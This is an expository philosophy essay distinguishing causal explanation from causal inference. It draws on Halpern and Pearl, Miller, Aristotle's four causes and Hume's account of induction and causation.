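# Causal Explanation and Causal Inference: Why Knowing the Causes Is Not Yet Answering "Why?"

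## What a why-question asks and what causal inference finds

Causal inference uses data and assumptions to find out whether one thing affects another and how strongly. A causal explanation answers a why-question by citing causes, and tells the person who asked something they didn't know. Causal inference is mainly the work of statisticians, epidemiologists and economists. Philosophers have studied explanation since Aristotle, and psychologists and computer scientists have taken it up more recently. People often confuse the two because anyone who knows what caused an event would seem able to explain it.

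An example from the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, retold by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008) in *Causes and Explanations*, suggests that the right answer to a why-question depends on what the asker already knows, even when the causes are the same. A Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who asks why he is ill, and knows about his job but nothing about asbestos, needs to hear about the connection between asbestos fibres and cancer. Someone who knows about that connection but not what Johansson did for a living needs to hear about the job. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, add an asker who knows neither thing. That person needs both the job and a general statement, for which they offer "70% of those who work with asbestos develop lung cancer" (the figure is illustrative, not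 a finding).

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, Gärdenfors (1980) argued more generally that to tell whether a set of sentences explains a fact, one has to evaluate them against what somebody already knows. Halpern and Pass (2025), who still use the Johansson example in *Causality Without Causal Models*, treat this as a familiar observation. What the asker knows is usually called their epistemic state, meaning the set of situations they still consider possible.

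A smaller case shows how an answer changes an epistemic state. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, Bob asks why, and she says that she was in Rome. Suppose Bob knows that she would tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else tanned her, such as a tanning salon. These three factors, each present or absent, give eight combinations, five of which fit the tan. Her answer leaves two. Rome was sunny in both, so Bob has learned about the weather although Alice never mentioned it. If he had known that it rained in Rome all week, the same true answer would have left him as puzzled as before. It might also have done little for him if he had already known about the trip.

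### Three questions about one illness

Someone investigating Johansson's illness may want to answer any of three questions. The first is whether asbestos affects the risk of lung cancer, and by how much. The second is whether asbestos caused Johansson's cancer. The third is a particular person's question about why he is ill.

A lawsuit shows how much the question about risk can differ from the question about the individual. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. As Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, the plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (in legal terms, general causation) and that it had done so in the individual women (specific causation). The court found for Pfizer. It held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation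 for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and left the matter open for 80. It also held that they could not establish specific causation in the two test cases they had chosen for closer attention.

Juanita, aged 55, is deciding whether to take Lipitor. She can decide by comparing two forecasts, one of her chance of diabetes with the drug and one of her chance without it. Getting the forecasts right is hard. People who want the treatment may be in worse health to begin with, so a plain comparison of takers with non-takers mixes up the effect of the drug with the effect of whatever led them to want it. (A factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect is a confounder.) But the question is clear enough, and suitable data could answer it. Now suppose Juanita takes 80 milligrams a day for three years and develops diabetes. She wants to know whether Lipitor was to blame. Dawid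 and Musio point out that there is no longer any unknown event to forecast, since everyone agrees that she took the drug and has the disease. The uncertainty is about the relation between the drug and the disease, and they think it problematic even to say what a question about that relation means.

According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), John Stuart Mill warned in 1843 that the effects of causes are usually much easier to study than the causes of effects, but most later writers ignored this distinction. Courts cannot avoid it, because an epidemiologist who testifies about one person's illness has evidence about groups. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes such testimony as at best indirectly relevant to any individual case.

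Even if we knew for certain how large the asbestos effect was and what part it played in Johansson's cancer, we would still have to decide what to tell his friend. According to Halpern and Pearl, we look for the actual cause of an event, meaning what caused it on that occasion, by taking the relevant facts as given and picking out the causes among them. An explanation, in their account, has to give the asker facts or causal connections they do not already have.

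Which answer is useful also depends on what the asker plans to do with it. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether fires come from thatch, from drought, from either, or only from the two together. He also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it, so it would be useful to tell him whether thatch is among the causes. A neighbour with a slate roof who wanted to know when to worry would do better to hear about the drought.

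### What the question takes for granted

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum. In "why does Johansson have lung cancer?" it is the fact that he has lung cancer. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, on which a why-question consists of the word "why" and a yes-or-no question. "Why did they do that?" contains "did they do that?", and whoever asks it assumes that the answer to the shorter question is yes. This assumption is the presupposition of the why-question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter definition from Belnap and Steel, on which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. If Johansson's doctors misread the scan and he does not have cancer, the question why he has it has no true answer. One can only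 reply that he does not have it, which logicians call a corrective answer, and most of them do not count it as a direct answer.

Causal inference does not presuppose an effect in this way. "No" is a good answer to the question whether Lipitor causes diabetes, and a trial that finds no effect may be excellent inference, but "no" does not answer a woman who asks why she has diabetes. The question whether Lipitor caused her diabetes falls somewhere between, since it takes for granted that she took Lipitor and has diabetes, and leaves open only whether the drug caused the illness.

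The explanandum, the fact to be explained, is also easy to mistake. Chajewska and Halpern give the case of a man who believes that it rained last night. If someone asks why he believes it, the wet grass he saw in the morning is a good answer, because seeing it caused the belief. But the wet grass does not explain why it rained. Likewise, a doctor may cite David's symptoms to explain why she thinks he has a certain disease, but the symptoms do not explain why he has it. In careless speech, "why does David have it?" can mean either question, but the doctor's belief and the disease have different causes.

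### Finding causes and explaining

The computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. Engineers were trying to build software that could explain its decisions to people, and he thought most of them relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller uses "explanation" for two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The product is the resulting answer. In the social process, typically a conversation, the explainer passes on enough for the other person to understand the causes. Social scientists call identifying causes "attribution", and for Miller it is only one part of the cognitive process.

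Miller therefore says that causal attribution is not causal explanation. Extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is attribution. A viewer might build an explanation from the chain, but in Miller's view nobody has given her one. One of his reasons is that lay users cannot be expected to interpret a causal chain, however well someone presents it. Another is that people hardly ever want the complete cause of an event; they pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and they usually have in mind some alternative that they expected instead. An explainer must also judge what the listener already believes. Miller adds that for many AI models attribution is the easiest part of the problem, because the builders can read the causes off the model.

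These reasons are not equally strong. The point about lay users is limited to people who can't read a causal chain, and a trained reader might find everything she wanted in one. Miller's wording allows for this, since he says only that the display is not "necessarily" an explanation. Selection is a stronger reason, because a full list of causes doesn't indicate which ones to mention. Johansson's case adds a reason that applies to experts too, since a specialist who had known every step from fibre to tumour for years could follow the whole chain and learn nothing.

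An example in *Preliminaries* (2023), the first chapter of a book on explanation, suggests that even a well-chosen answer to a why-question can fail to explain. A bad teacher gives his students sentences to learn for an exam. One correctly states that certain heavenly bodies move as they do because of their masses and locations, and another gives the law of gravitation that connects the motions to the masses and locations. The students cannot follow the mathematics, and the teacher does nothing to help. It seems right to say that he has told them why the bodies move as they do but has not explained it to them.

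Whether this matters depends on what a theory of explanation is for. In the encyclopedia entry *Causal explanation*, Skow defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and elsewhere he has argued that scientists who kept answering such questions but gave up explaining would be no worse as scientists. (*Preliminaries* contains the reply that science also aims at understanding, which a correct answer may fail to produce.) On Skow's definition, "because he worked with asbestos" is a true answer to the question about Johansson no matter who hears it, and the listener affects only whether it is worth saying. The philosopher Michael Strevens takes a similar view, which Harding and colleagues quote in order to argue against it. He compares studying how scientists communicate to the way an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion in order to see past it. The disagreement is over whether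 the listener's ignorance is part of what makes something an explanation, or only a reason for choosing one explanation over another. The Johansson example does not settle this, since both sides can describe it in their own terms.

### Three senses of "causal inference"

The term "causal inference" is also confusing because philosophers, statisticians and psychologists use it differently. When philosophers discuss causal inference in David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, they mean the step from something observed to something expected, based on past experience. For example, a man who has watched many asbestos workers fall ill expects the next one to fall ill. "Inference from experience" is a better name for this. Statisticians want to know whether the next worker would have stayed healthy in a different job, which they cannot observe directly because he cannot both take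 the job and not take it. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe causal inference as answering "what if" questions by comparing observed outcomes with unobserved ones. Among psychologists, Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, say that a doctor who works back from symptoms to a disease is making a causal inference.

The contrast with explanation concerns only the statistical sense of causal inference, and even there, not all statisticians separate the two. Cinelli and colleagues list "providing explanations for observed phenomena" among the aims of causal inference, and one of their examples is why someone had an adverse outcome. They seem to mean what caused an observed effect, which Miller would call attribution. Their definition does not include the person who asks. This is a reasonable way for a statistician to use the word "explanation",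 but it leaves out what distinguished Johansson's friend from the specialist.

### What is in dispute

If Miller is right, causal knowledge is not sufficient for explanation. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva give examples that support this view. The Big Bang does not explain today's inflation rates, and the presence of oxygen does not normally explain a wildfire in California, though both are among the causes. David Lewis, however, holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. By that standard, mentioning the oxygen explains the fire a little, though unhelpfully.

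A second claim is that one can explain an event without knowing all its causes. Hardly anyone would deny a weak form of this. As Miller observes, most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without tracing the causes back to the beginning of the universe. The dispute is over whether such an explanation is complete. For Skow, the complete answer to "why did it happen?" lists every cause, and anything less is partial, just as "some people from Massachusetts" is a partial answer to "who came to the party?" Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, thinks an answer that lists few causes can be complete, provided the question was why one thing happened rather than another.

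The claim that some explanations cite no cause at all is more contentious. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva cite mathematical explanations as the usual example, and Skow mentions a woman who fails to share twenty-three strawberries equally among three children because twenty-three is not divisible by three. Chajewska and Halpern hold that all explanations are causal, though they argue from cases of illness and rain.

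## Aristotle's four kinds of answer to "why?"

Greek philosophers looked for the causes of things well before Aristotle (384–322 BC), but he thought they did so without a clear idea of what a cause is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, he compared them to untrained boxers who sometimes land a good punch. Aristotle says in the *Physics* that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it. He distinguishes four kinds of answer to "why?", only one of which most English speakers today would call a cause.

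### Matter, form, source of change and end

Aristotle's word for what an answer to "why?" cites is *aitia* (sometimes *aition*; plural *aitiai*), traditionally translated as "cause". He distinguishes four kinds, which later writers call the material, formal, efficient and final causes. The material cause is the matter a thing comes from and still consists of, like the bronze of a statue. The formal cause is the thing's form, or what it is to be that thing. Aristotle's example is the octave, whose form is the ratio 2:1. (A string stopped at half its length sounds an octave higher.) The efficient cause is the source of a change, as a father is of his child. The final cause is the end, "that for the sake of which" something happens. If we ask why a man is walking about and hear "to be healthy", we think we have the *aitia*.

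Aristotle gives his examples as a scattered list. *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle* (Stein 2011) points out that the habit of illustrating all four answers with one object, usually a statue, dates from late antiquity. The statue's matter is the bronze and its form is the shape. Aristotle accepts the sculptor as the source of change, but he thinks it more exact to name the art of casting bronze, because that knowledge accounts for the steps that lead from a lump of metal to a statue, whoever has it. The end depends on what we are asking about. It is the statue if we want to know why someone made a mould and melted the bronze, but if we want to know why there is a statue at all, the end might be to commemorate a victory.

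The statue example can be misleading because a form is often not a shape. For Aristotle, the soul is the form of a living body, and a constitution is the form of a state. Not everything has all four aitiai. An eclipse of the moon has no matter, and a chance event does not happen for the sake of an end.

Hocutt (1974), in *Aristotle's Four Becauses*, uses an event, the death of Socrates, instead of an object, which makes it clearer that the four answers belong to different questions. If the question is what brought on his death, the answer is the hemlock. If it is what sort of being he was, that he could die at all, the answer is that he was a man. If it is what he was made of, the answer is living flesh, and if it is what purpose the execution served, the answer is that it made his enemies happy.

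All four answers can be true together, and Hocutt thinks each can be complete by itself. On this view, textbooks got Aristotle badly wrong when they said that the four causes combine to produce a thing. That would mean the hemlock and the enemies' pleasure acted together to kill Socrates. If an account of the poisoning leaves something out, adding a remark about human nature will not complete it. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, by contrast, an explanation of many natural things is no explanation at all if it omits any of the four causes. Hocutt's reading suits the death of Socrates better, since a coroner who is asked how he died can answer fully by reporting the hemlock.

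### Causes or "becauses"

Vlastos (1969), in *Reasons and Causes in the Phaedo*, made the best-known case against translating aitia as "cause". To call X the aitia of Y, he argued, is to say no more than that Y is so because of X, and he illustrated this with examples adapted from Aristotle. The Persians invaded Attica because the Athenians had raided Sardis. A statue is heavy because it is bronze. A man walks after dinner because of his health. (Vlastos's remaining example is a step in a geometrical proof, where one proposition entails another and nothing causes anything.)

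The raid on Sardis is a cause in the ordinary sense, an earlier event that led to a later one. But it would be odd to say that bronze causes itself to be heavy. The man's health does not exist yet and may never exist, so it cannot cause him to walk. We can find a cause in his wish to be healthy and his belief that walking will help, but a Greek speaker would readily have said that the aitia of the walks was health itself.

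Hocutt agrees and proposes "explanation" as the better translation. He says that in English a cause is an agent or event that produces something, and that only the efficient aitia fits that description.

The choice of word affects whether we read Aristotle as saying that every explanation cites a cause. If "cause" is the right translation, he thought every scientific explanation cites one, though his notion of cause was much wider than ours. If a cause is only what brings about a change, three of his four kinds of answer to "why?" cite no cause.

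Hankinson (1998), in *Cause and Explanation in Ancient Greek Thought*, separates the two notions that translators have to choose between. Causes are things in the world, such as events, agents and states of affairs, while explanations consist of propositions. He adds that how one describes the cause matters to an explanation, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. In an example of Aristotle's, the sculptor Polyclitus, who happens to be pale, makes a statue. A pale man therefore made the statue, but his paleness doesn't explain how it came about. Aristotle calls the pale man an incidental cause and ranks the sculptor above him. This gives some support to both translations, since "cause" is the natural word for something that includes the pale man at all, and "explanation" for something that puts the sculptor first.

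Stein objects to "explanation" for a different reason. Aristotle lists pieces of bronze, builders and goals, none of which is a statement. They explain other things only in the sense that the other things depend on them. If Aristotle had merely been sorting the ways people explain, he would have needed a way to exclude bad explanations, and it is hard to see what this could be except facts about what depends on what. The objection counts against anyone who, like Hocutt, takes an aitia to be a piece of reasoning. It is much weaker against Vlastos, whose aitiai are also things like bronze and health.

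Terence Irwin takes a position in between, treating the four as varieties of efficient cause. Stein thinks Julius Moravcsik, who called the aitia a "generative factor" in 1975, holds a similar view, though Stein also lists him among those who prefer to talk of explanations. *Cause and Explanation in Ancient Philosophy*, a 2025 collection, describes the definition of aitia as still difficult to establish.

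Formal answers can be empty, and a better translation won't fix that. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a physician says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "soporific virtue", which only means a power to make people sleepy. Hocutt defends such answers as blank cheques that later research may fill in. The word "gene" once meant simply whatever passes on a trait, and molecular biologists have since found out what does so. This is a fair defence of the physician as a researcher, but until the research is done, the person who asked has learned very little, perhaps only that the sleepiness came from the opium rather than from a warm bed.

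### Why the planets do not twinkle

Aristotle, in the *Posterior Analytics*, his work on scientific knowledge, distinguishes knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so. His main example is the planets, which shine steadily while the stars twinkle. He assumes that we have learned from observation that things which do not twinkle are near. We can then argue as follows:

- Whatever does not twinkle is near.
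- The planets do not twinkle.
- Therefore the planets are near.

This is a syllogism, an argument from two premises that share a term. The shared term, which logicians call the middle term, is "does not twinkle". Anyone who accepts the premises has a good reason to believe that the planets are near. But the steadiness of their light is not what makes them near. Aristotle therefore exchanges the two properties:

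- Whatever is near does not twinkle.
- The planets are near.
- Therefore the planets do not twinkle.

The middle term is now nearness, and nearness is why the planets do not twinkle. The two properties can be swapped because Aristotle takes being near and not twinkling to belong to exactly the same things, so each can serve as a sign of the other.

If we grant him this, both arguments are valid and all their premises are true. Only the argument from nearness explains its conclusion, because only its middle term picks out the cause. This is a problem for Hocutt, who says we should judge an explanation by exactly the standards for a sound argument: the premises must be true and the conclusion must follow from them. The argument from steady light to nearness meets both standards, but Aristotle denies that it gives the reason why. Twentieth-century philosophers met the same difficulty with a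 flagpole and its shadow.

An effect is often easier to observe than its cause, so people end up with proofs that do not explain. Anyone can see that a planet shines steadily, but not how far away it is. Likewise, Aristotle says, we infer that the moon is a sphere from the way it waxes, although it waxes that way because it is a sphere.

In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle explains how nearness prevents twinkling. He says that we see by means of a ray, which reaches the planets at full strength but is weak and shaky by the time it gets to the stars, and that we mistake the ray's trembling for a movement of the star. In fact, stars twinkle because moving air bends their light irregularly. Planets are near enough to appear as tiny discs, over which the irregularities mostly cancel out. Nearness is therefore part of the modern explanation too, so Aristotle correctly answered "why don't the planets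 twinkle?" but was mistaken about how nearness has this effect.

Aristotle also rejects answers that are too remote. Suppose someone asks why a wall does not breathe and is told that it is not an animal. Since only animals breathe (in Aristotle's biology), this proves that the wall does not. But if not being an animal were the cause of not breathing, he argues, then being an animal would be the cause of breathing, and some animals do not breathe. He compares the answer to Anacharsis's remark that the Scythians have no flute-players because they have no vines.

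This rule seems too strict. A fire cannot start without oxygen, but oxygen alone does not start fires, so by Aristotle's rule a lack of oxygen could never be the strict reason why something failed to burn. But most people would accept it as the reason if somebody had just pumped the air out of the room.

One person may also know that something is so while another knows why. In another of Aristotle's examples, physicians know that circular wounds heal slowly, but it takes a geometer to know why. He adds that those who know the reason often don't know the fact, because they have not observed it. *Explanation and Ontological Reasoning* (Mulder, 1996) quotes a passage of the *Metaphysics* in which he concedes that people with experience succeed in practice better than people who have theory without it. He still considers the people with experience less wise, because they know that a thing is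 so but not why.

This differs slightly from the distinction between causal inference and causal explanation. Someone who has established that asbestos causes lung cancer knows a fact, but it is a fact about a cause and supplies the middle term for explaining why asbestos workers fall ill. Aristotle also leaves out the person who asks. In his account, the planets' nearness explains their steady light whether or not anyone needs the explanation. He does say in the *Physics* that we have to begin from what is clear to us, which differs from what is clear by nature, but that is a point about the order in which people learn things.

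### What teeth are for

A man who walks for his health wants to be healthy. Aristotle holds that teeth also serve a purpose, although no such desire is involved in their growth. Front teeth are sharp for the sake of tearing food, and molars are broad for the sake of grinding it. In the *Physics* he defends this view against an opponent who argues that rain does not fall to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and comes down, and the corn grows as a result. If the rain rots a crop on the threshing floor, we do not say that it fell in order to do that. The opponent suggests that teeth may be similar, coming up as they do of necessity and being useful only by coincidence. On this view, animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the rest perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" imagined by the earlier philosopher Empedocles.

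Aristotle replies that teeth come up in this way always or nearly always, whereas chance results do not occur so regularly. We call frequent rain a coincidence in summer but not in winter. He supposes that whatever happens is either a coincidence or for an end. Since the growth of teeth is too regular to be a coincidence, he concludes that it must be for an end.

This argument fails as a proof. Lunar eclipses are regular too, and Aristotle himself says in the *Metaphysics* that they have no final cause, so not everything is either a coincidence or for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more sympathetically reads him as seeking the best explanation, rather than a proof, of why teeth regularly grow in the way the animal needs. His opponent can attribute this match only to luck, which does not explain a regularity. An eclipse meets no one's needs, so on this reading it is not a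 counterexample.

Even so, it is unclear how an end explains anything. Aristotle claims in another chapter of the *Posterior Analytics* that each of the four causes can be the middle term of a proof. Hocutt shows that Aristotle's own example of an end does not work. In it, walking after supper prevents regurgitation, and preventing regurgitation is healthy, so walking after supper is healthy. Health should be the middle term, but it appears in the conclusion. Hocutt suspects that Aristotle confused explaining an action with giving reasons for it. Health is a reason to walk after supper even for a man who never does. The same doubt applies to an animal's teeth. Being able to tear food is good for the animal, but this alone does not show that the benefit had any part in how the teeth got there.

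In the seventeenth century, philosophers turned against final causes. Francis Bacon, in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), listed some typical ones, including Aristotle's suggestion that leaves are there to protect the fruit. He assigned them to metaphysics without calling them false, and complained that in physics they had kept people from searching for physical causes. René Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that looking for final causes is useless in physics because God's purposes are beyond us.

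Descartes's objection assumes that an end is somebody's intention, which Aristotle denied. Spiders make webs without deliberating, and Aristotle thought it absurd to conclude that the webs have no purpose. Bacon's complaint is harder to answer. Someone who is satisfied that front teeth are for tearing food may never ask how they grow. Aristotle accepted that teeth must grow by some material process, but apparently could not say what it was.

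The usual modern defence of such explanations comes from the American philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 paper "Functions". On his analysis, "the function of X is to do Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both results of having a heart, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. For living things, the "because" refers to natural selection. Ancestors with sharper front teeth tore their food more easily, had more offspring, and passed on their sharper teeth. The benefit therefore helps explain why animals have such teeth now, but it is a benefit that earlier animals got from earlier teeth, so nothing in the future has to act on the past.

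Aristotle's opponent gave part of this explanation when he said that well-formed animals survived and the others died. But he did not say that the survivors' offspring resemble them, so he could not answer Aristotle's point about regularity. If offspring inherit the survivors' traits, teeth can match an animal's needs generation after generation without planning or coincidence.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1984 that natural selection explains the makeup of a population but not the traits of its individual members. Suppose a school admits to a certain room only children who can already read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any one child can, which depends on things like the child's lessons. On this view, selection explains why a population consists of animals with sharp front teeth, while genetics and embryology explain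 why a particular animal has them. Other philosophers dispute this. Even if Sober is right, selection can still answer Aristotle's question, which was why animals of a certain kind typically have such teeth, not why any one animal does.

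## Hume on inferring effects from causes

David Hume rejected Aristotle's division of causes. Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist*, quotes a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) in which Hume concludes that all causes are of the same kind. In Hume's view, if things of one sort constantly go together with things of another, which he calls "constant conjunction", there is what Aristotle called an efficient cause, and otherwise there is no cause at all.

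Hume's most famous argument is about why we believe things, not why they happen. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he imagines a man who believes that his friend is in France because he received a letter from him. The letter is an effect of the friend's being there and explains only why the man believes it, just as wet grass explains only why someone believes it rained.

### The problem of induction

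Section IV of the *Enquiry* concerns inference from experience, which philosophers now usually call induction. Hume's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When we form beliefs about facts beyond what we perceive or remember, we rely on the relation of cause and effect.
2. We learn what causes what only from experience.
3. Whenever we draw a conclusion from experience, we assume that the future will resemble the past.
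4. Nobody can demonstrate this assumption in the way one demonstrates a theorem, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course.
5. Nobody can prove it from experience either, because by step 3 any such proof would already assume it.
6. There are no other kinds of argument.
7. Therefore no argument takes us from what we have observed to what we expect.

Most people readily accept step 2 for gunpowder and magnets but resist it for billiard balls, because they feel they would have known at first sight that a moving ball sets another in motion. Hume asks us to imagine one ball rolling straight towards another, and to forget everything we have seen balls do. Both balls might come to rest, or the first might roll back or jump off sideways. We can conceive of any of these without contradiction, and nothing visible in the first ball favours one over the others.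 A physicist can calculate how the second ball will move, but only from laws of motion that somebody had to learn from experience. Hume says that mathematics helps us apply such laws but could never have led us to them.

Bread illustrates the later steps. It has nourished us up to now, and we expect a new loaf that looks the same to nourish us too. Hume asks what argument leads from the first claim to the second. No demonstration can do this, since we can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. The past regularity of nature doesn't help either, because it is one more fact about the past and supports a conclusion about tomorrow's bread only if the past is a guide to the future.

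An example in Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, a 2018 encyclopedia entry, suggests that the past success of trusting experience does little to justify it. Suppose a man expects that whatever has mostly happened until now will mostly not happen in future. His predictions have mostly been wrong, so by his own rule he can expect them to be mostly right from now on. His argument supports his rule in the same way that our argument from past success supports induction, so this kind of argument gives us no reason to prefer induction to his rule.

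Step 3 is easier to attack, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but she should not expect to be under 40 on the next one. According to Henderson, Elliott Sober and others have argued that each inference from experience relies on some assumption about how nature is uniform, but that it does not follow that they all rely on the same one. If they rely on different ones, we can support each assumption by a further inference that rests on another assumption, and so on, which turns the circle in step 5 into a regress. Sober thinks the sceptical conclusion still follows, but the philosopher of science John Norton thinks the regress comes to a harmless end. The objection shows that Hume stated the problem too simply, but an endless chain of support is not obviously better than a circular one.

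### Custom

Hume thinks custom, or habit, leads us to expect the second ball to move, since no argument does. He imagines an intelligent adult who has just come into the world. This person would see one event follow another but have no idea that any of them caused another. After seeing flame and heat together many times, he could not help expecting heat whenever he saw a flame.

One of Hume's reasons for thinking that custom does this work is that repetition makes such a difference to us. Eggs look very much alike, but nobody who has tasted one expects them all to taste the same. We become confident only after many trials, whereas reason, he says, would draw the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred exactly like it. This is not decisive. Repeated trials help to rule out coincidence, so a reasoner has grounds for trusting a hundred more than one. (Those grounds do depend on taking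 the trials as a fair guide to cases nobody has seen, which is the assumption in dispute.)

Hume's other reason is better. A small child who has burnt her hand on a candle avoids candles afterwards. Even if a philosopher one day finds a subtle argument that the past is a guide to the future, the child can't have relied on it.

### Looking for the connection

We usually think that a cause makes its effect happen, rather than just coming before it, and that there is a "necessary connection" between the two. Hume held that every idea is a copy of some earlier impression (a sensation or feeling), so in Section VII he looks for the impression from which we copied the idea of necessary connection.

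When one ball strikes another, we see the first move and then the second, but we see no connection between them. Hume argues that we do not perceive a connection in ourselves either, although we seem to feel our own power when we move an arm. If we perceived this power, we would know, before trying to move them, why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. We would also know how the power works, whereas anatomists had to discover that the will acts on the arm through nerves and muscles. Hume adds that a man whose arm has just become paralysed feels the same power over it as a healthy man. This last point is weak, because the paralysed man may be mistaken about what he can do, and his mistake would not show that the healthy man is mistaken too.

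Some of Hume's predecessors, such as Nicolas Malebranche, had concluded that God moves the second ball whenever the first one strikes it. Hume answers that we don't understand how a mind moves a ball any better than we understand how another ball does.

The billiard balls behave the same way whether someone is watching his first collision or has already watched hundreds. But when the experienced observer sees the first ball approach the second, his mind passes at once to the expectation that the second will move, and he feels this transition. Hume concludes that this feeling is the impression from which we get our idea of a necessary connection between events.

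### Two definitions of "cause", and a sentence that fits neither

Hume then gives two definitions of cause. On the regularity definition, A causes B if B follows A and something like B follows everything like A. On the mental definition, A causes B if B follows A and the appearance of A always leads us to think of B. For example, if we say that a string's vibration causes a sound, we mean either that similar sounds have followed all similar vibrations, or that we expect the sound when we notice the vibration.

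*Hume's Two Definitions* (2011) points out that the definitions do not pick out the same cases. Carbon monoxide regularly killed people in closed rooms long before anyone had heard of it, so its presence could not have led anyone to think of that effect. Millican argues that Hume meant the regularity definition to settle what causes what, and the mental one to show where the idea of a cause comes from. His evidence includes an argument in the *Treatise* that motion in the body can cause thoughts. Hume's opponents felt no inclination to infer thoughts from motion, but Hume considered the constant conjunction of the two enough for causation.

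Right after giving the regularity definition, Hume restates it "in other words": "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. *Hume's Two Definitions of Cause*, a chapter on research methods, treats it as a separate definition and objects that "in other words" makes two quite different approaches look equivalent.

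Hume's regularity and counterfactual definitions of a cause are not equivalent. Suppose that a church clock always strikes the hour a few seconds before the town hall clock. By the regularity definition, the church clock causes the town hall clock to strike. But the town hall clock would have struck this morning even if the church clock had stopped last night, so by the counterfactual definition the church clock is not the cause.

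Elsewhere Hume says that the same effect never arises except from the same cause, but this does not close the gap in the case of the clocks. The town hall clock has never struck without the church clock striking first, and the counterfactual is still false.

A counterfactual can also be true where there is no regularity. It may well be that Mr Johansson would not have had lung cancer if he had never worked with asbestos, although many asbestos workers never get it. Hume would probably answer that we have not described the cause fully, since he thought that irregular effects always come from hidden differences in the causes. Even if Hume is right, we can believe the counterfactual about Johansson without knowing those differences.

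Hume's counterfactual restatement is closer than either of his definitions to what statisticians now mean by causal inference. David Lewis made such counterfactuals the basis of a theory of causation in 1973. They are awkward for Hume because he says that all our knowledge of causes comes from experience, and nobody has ever observed what would have happened if the church clock had stopped when in fact it kept running.

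### Rules for finding causes

None of this led Hume to give up looking for causes. He wrote in the *Enquiry* that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience. In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a short section of the earlier *Treatise*, he gave eight rules for using experience well.

For Hume, a cause must come before its effect and be next to it in space and time, and the two must constantly go together. The same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect always comes from the same cause. If different things have the same effect, we should look for what they have in common, and if similar things have different effects, we should look for how they differ. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces a part of the effect. Hume warns against relying on this rule after only a few trials. Warmth, for example,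 is pleasant up to a point and then becomes painful. If something exists for a while without the effect, it is not the whole cause.

Hume thought such rules were easy to invent and extremely difficult to apply. Any event has many circumstances around it, and to find out which of them matter we have to make new experiments, leaving out one after another. With the clocks, we could stop the church clock, which a statistician would call an intervention. The town hall clock would still strike, so the conjunction would no longer be constant. We can therefore correct the mistake with Hume's method, but not with his regularity definition if nobody ever stops the clock, because the conjunction then remains constant.

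The rules also raise a problem about the argument of Section IV. If no argument supports any inference from experience, it is hard to see how some of these inferences can be better than others.

### What was Hume denying?

Most readers have taken Hume to be a sceptic who showed that we have no justification for any belief about what we have not observed. Bertrand Russell thought that if nobody could answer Hume, there was "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". The sceptical reading requires a further premise after step 7, that we have no right to draw an inference unless an argument supports it.

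Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume held this premise. As Henderson reports, they take his conclusion to be the psychological claim that the mental process producing our expectations is not reasoning. The example of the child and the candle suits this reading, since it shows how the child came to her belief but not whether she was right to hold it. So does the fact that Hume went on to recommend rules. But Hume also asks what argument "secures" us against the possibility that nature will change, and says that as a practical man he is satisfied but as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation of the inference. These sound like questions about justification. Falkenstein, in *Early Modern Philosophy*, also questions how someone who only describes the workings of the mind could call one natural way of forming beliefs legitimate and another illegitimate. The descriptive reading seems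 right about Hume's conclusion in Section IV, but it leaves the authority of his rules unexplained.

The dispute over the "New Hume" concerns causation rather than induction. John Wright, in 1983, and Galen Strawson, in 1989, argued that Hume believed in real causal powers in objects and denied only that we can know their nature. In the 2014 edition of *The Secret Connexion*, Strawson adds that the regularity theory of causation is indefensible and that Hume never held it. Strawson can cite many passages in the *Enquiry*, where Hume often mentions "secret powers" and says that the regular course of nature depends on powers and forces of which we are ignorant. But in a footnote to one of these passages, Hume warns that he is using the word "power" in a loose and popular sense.

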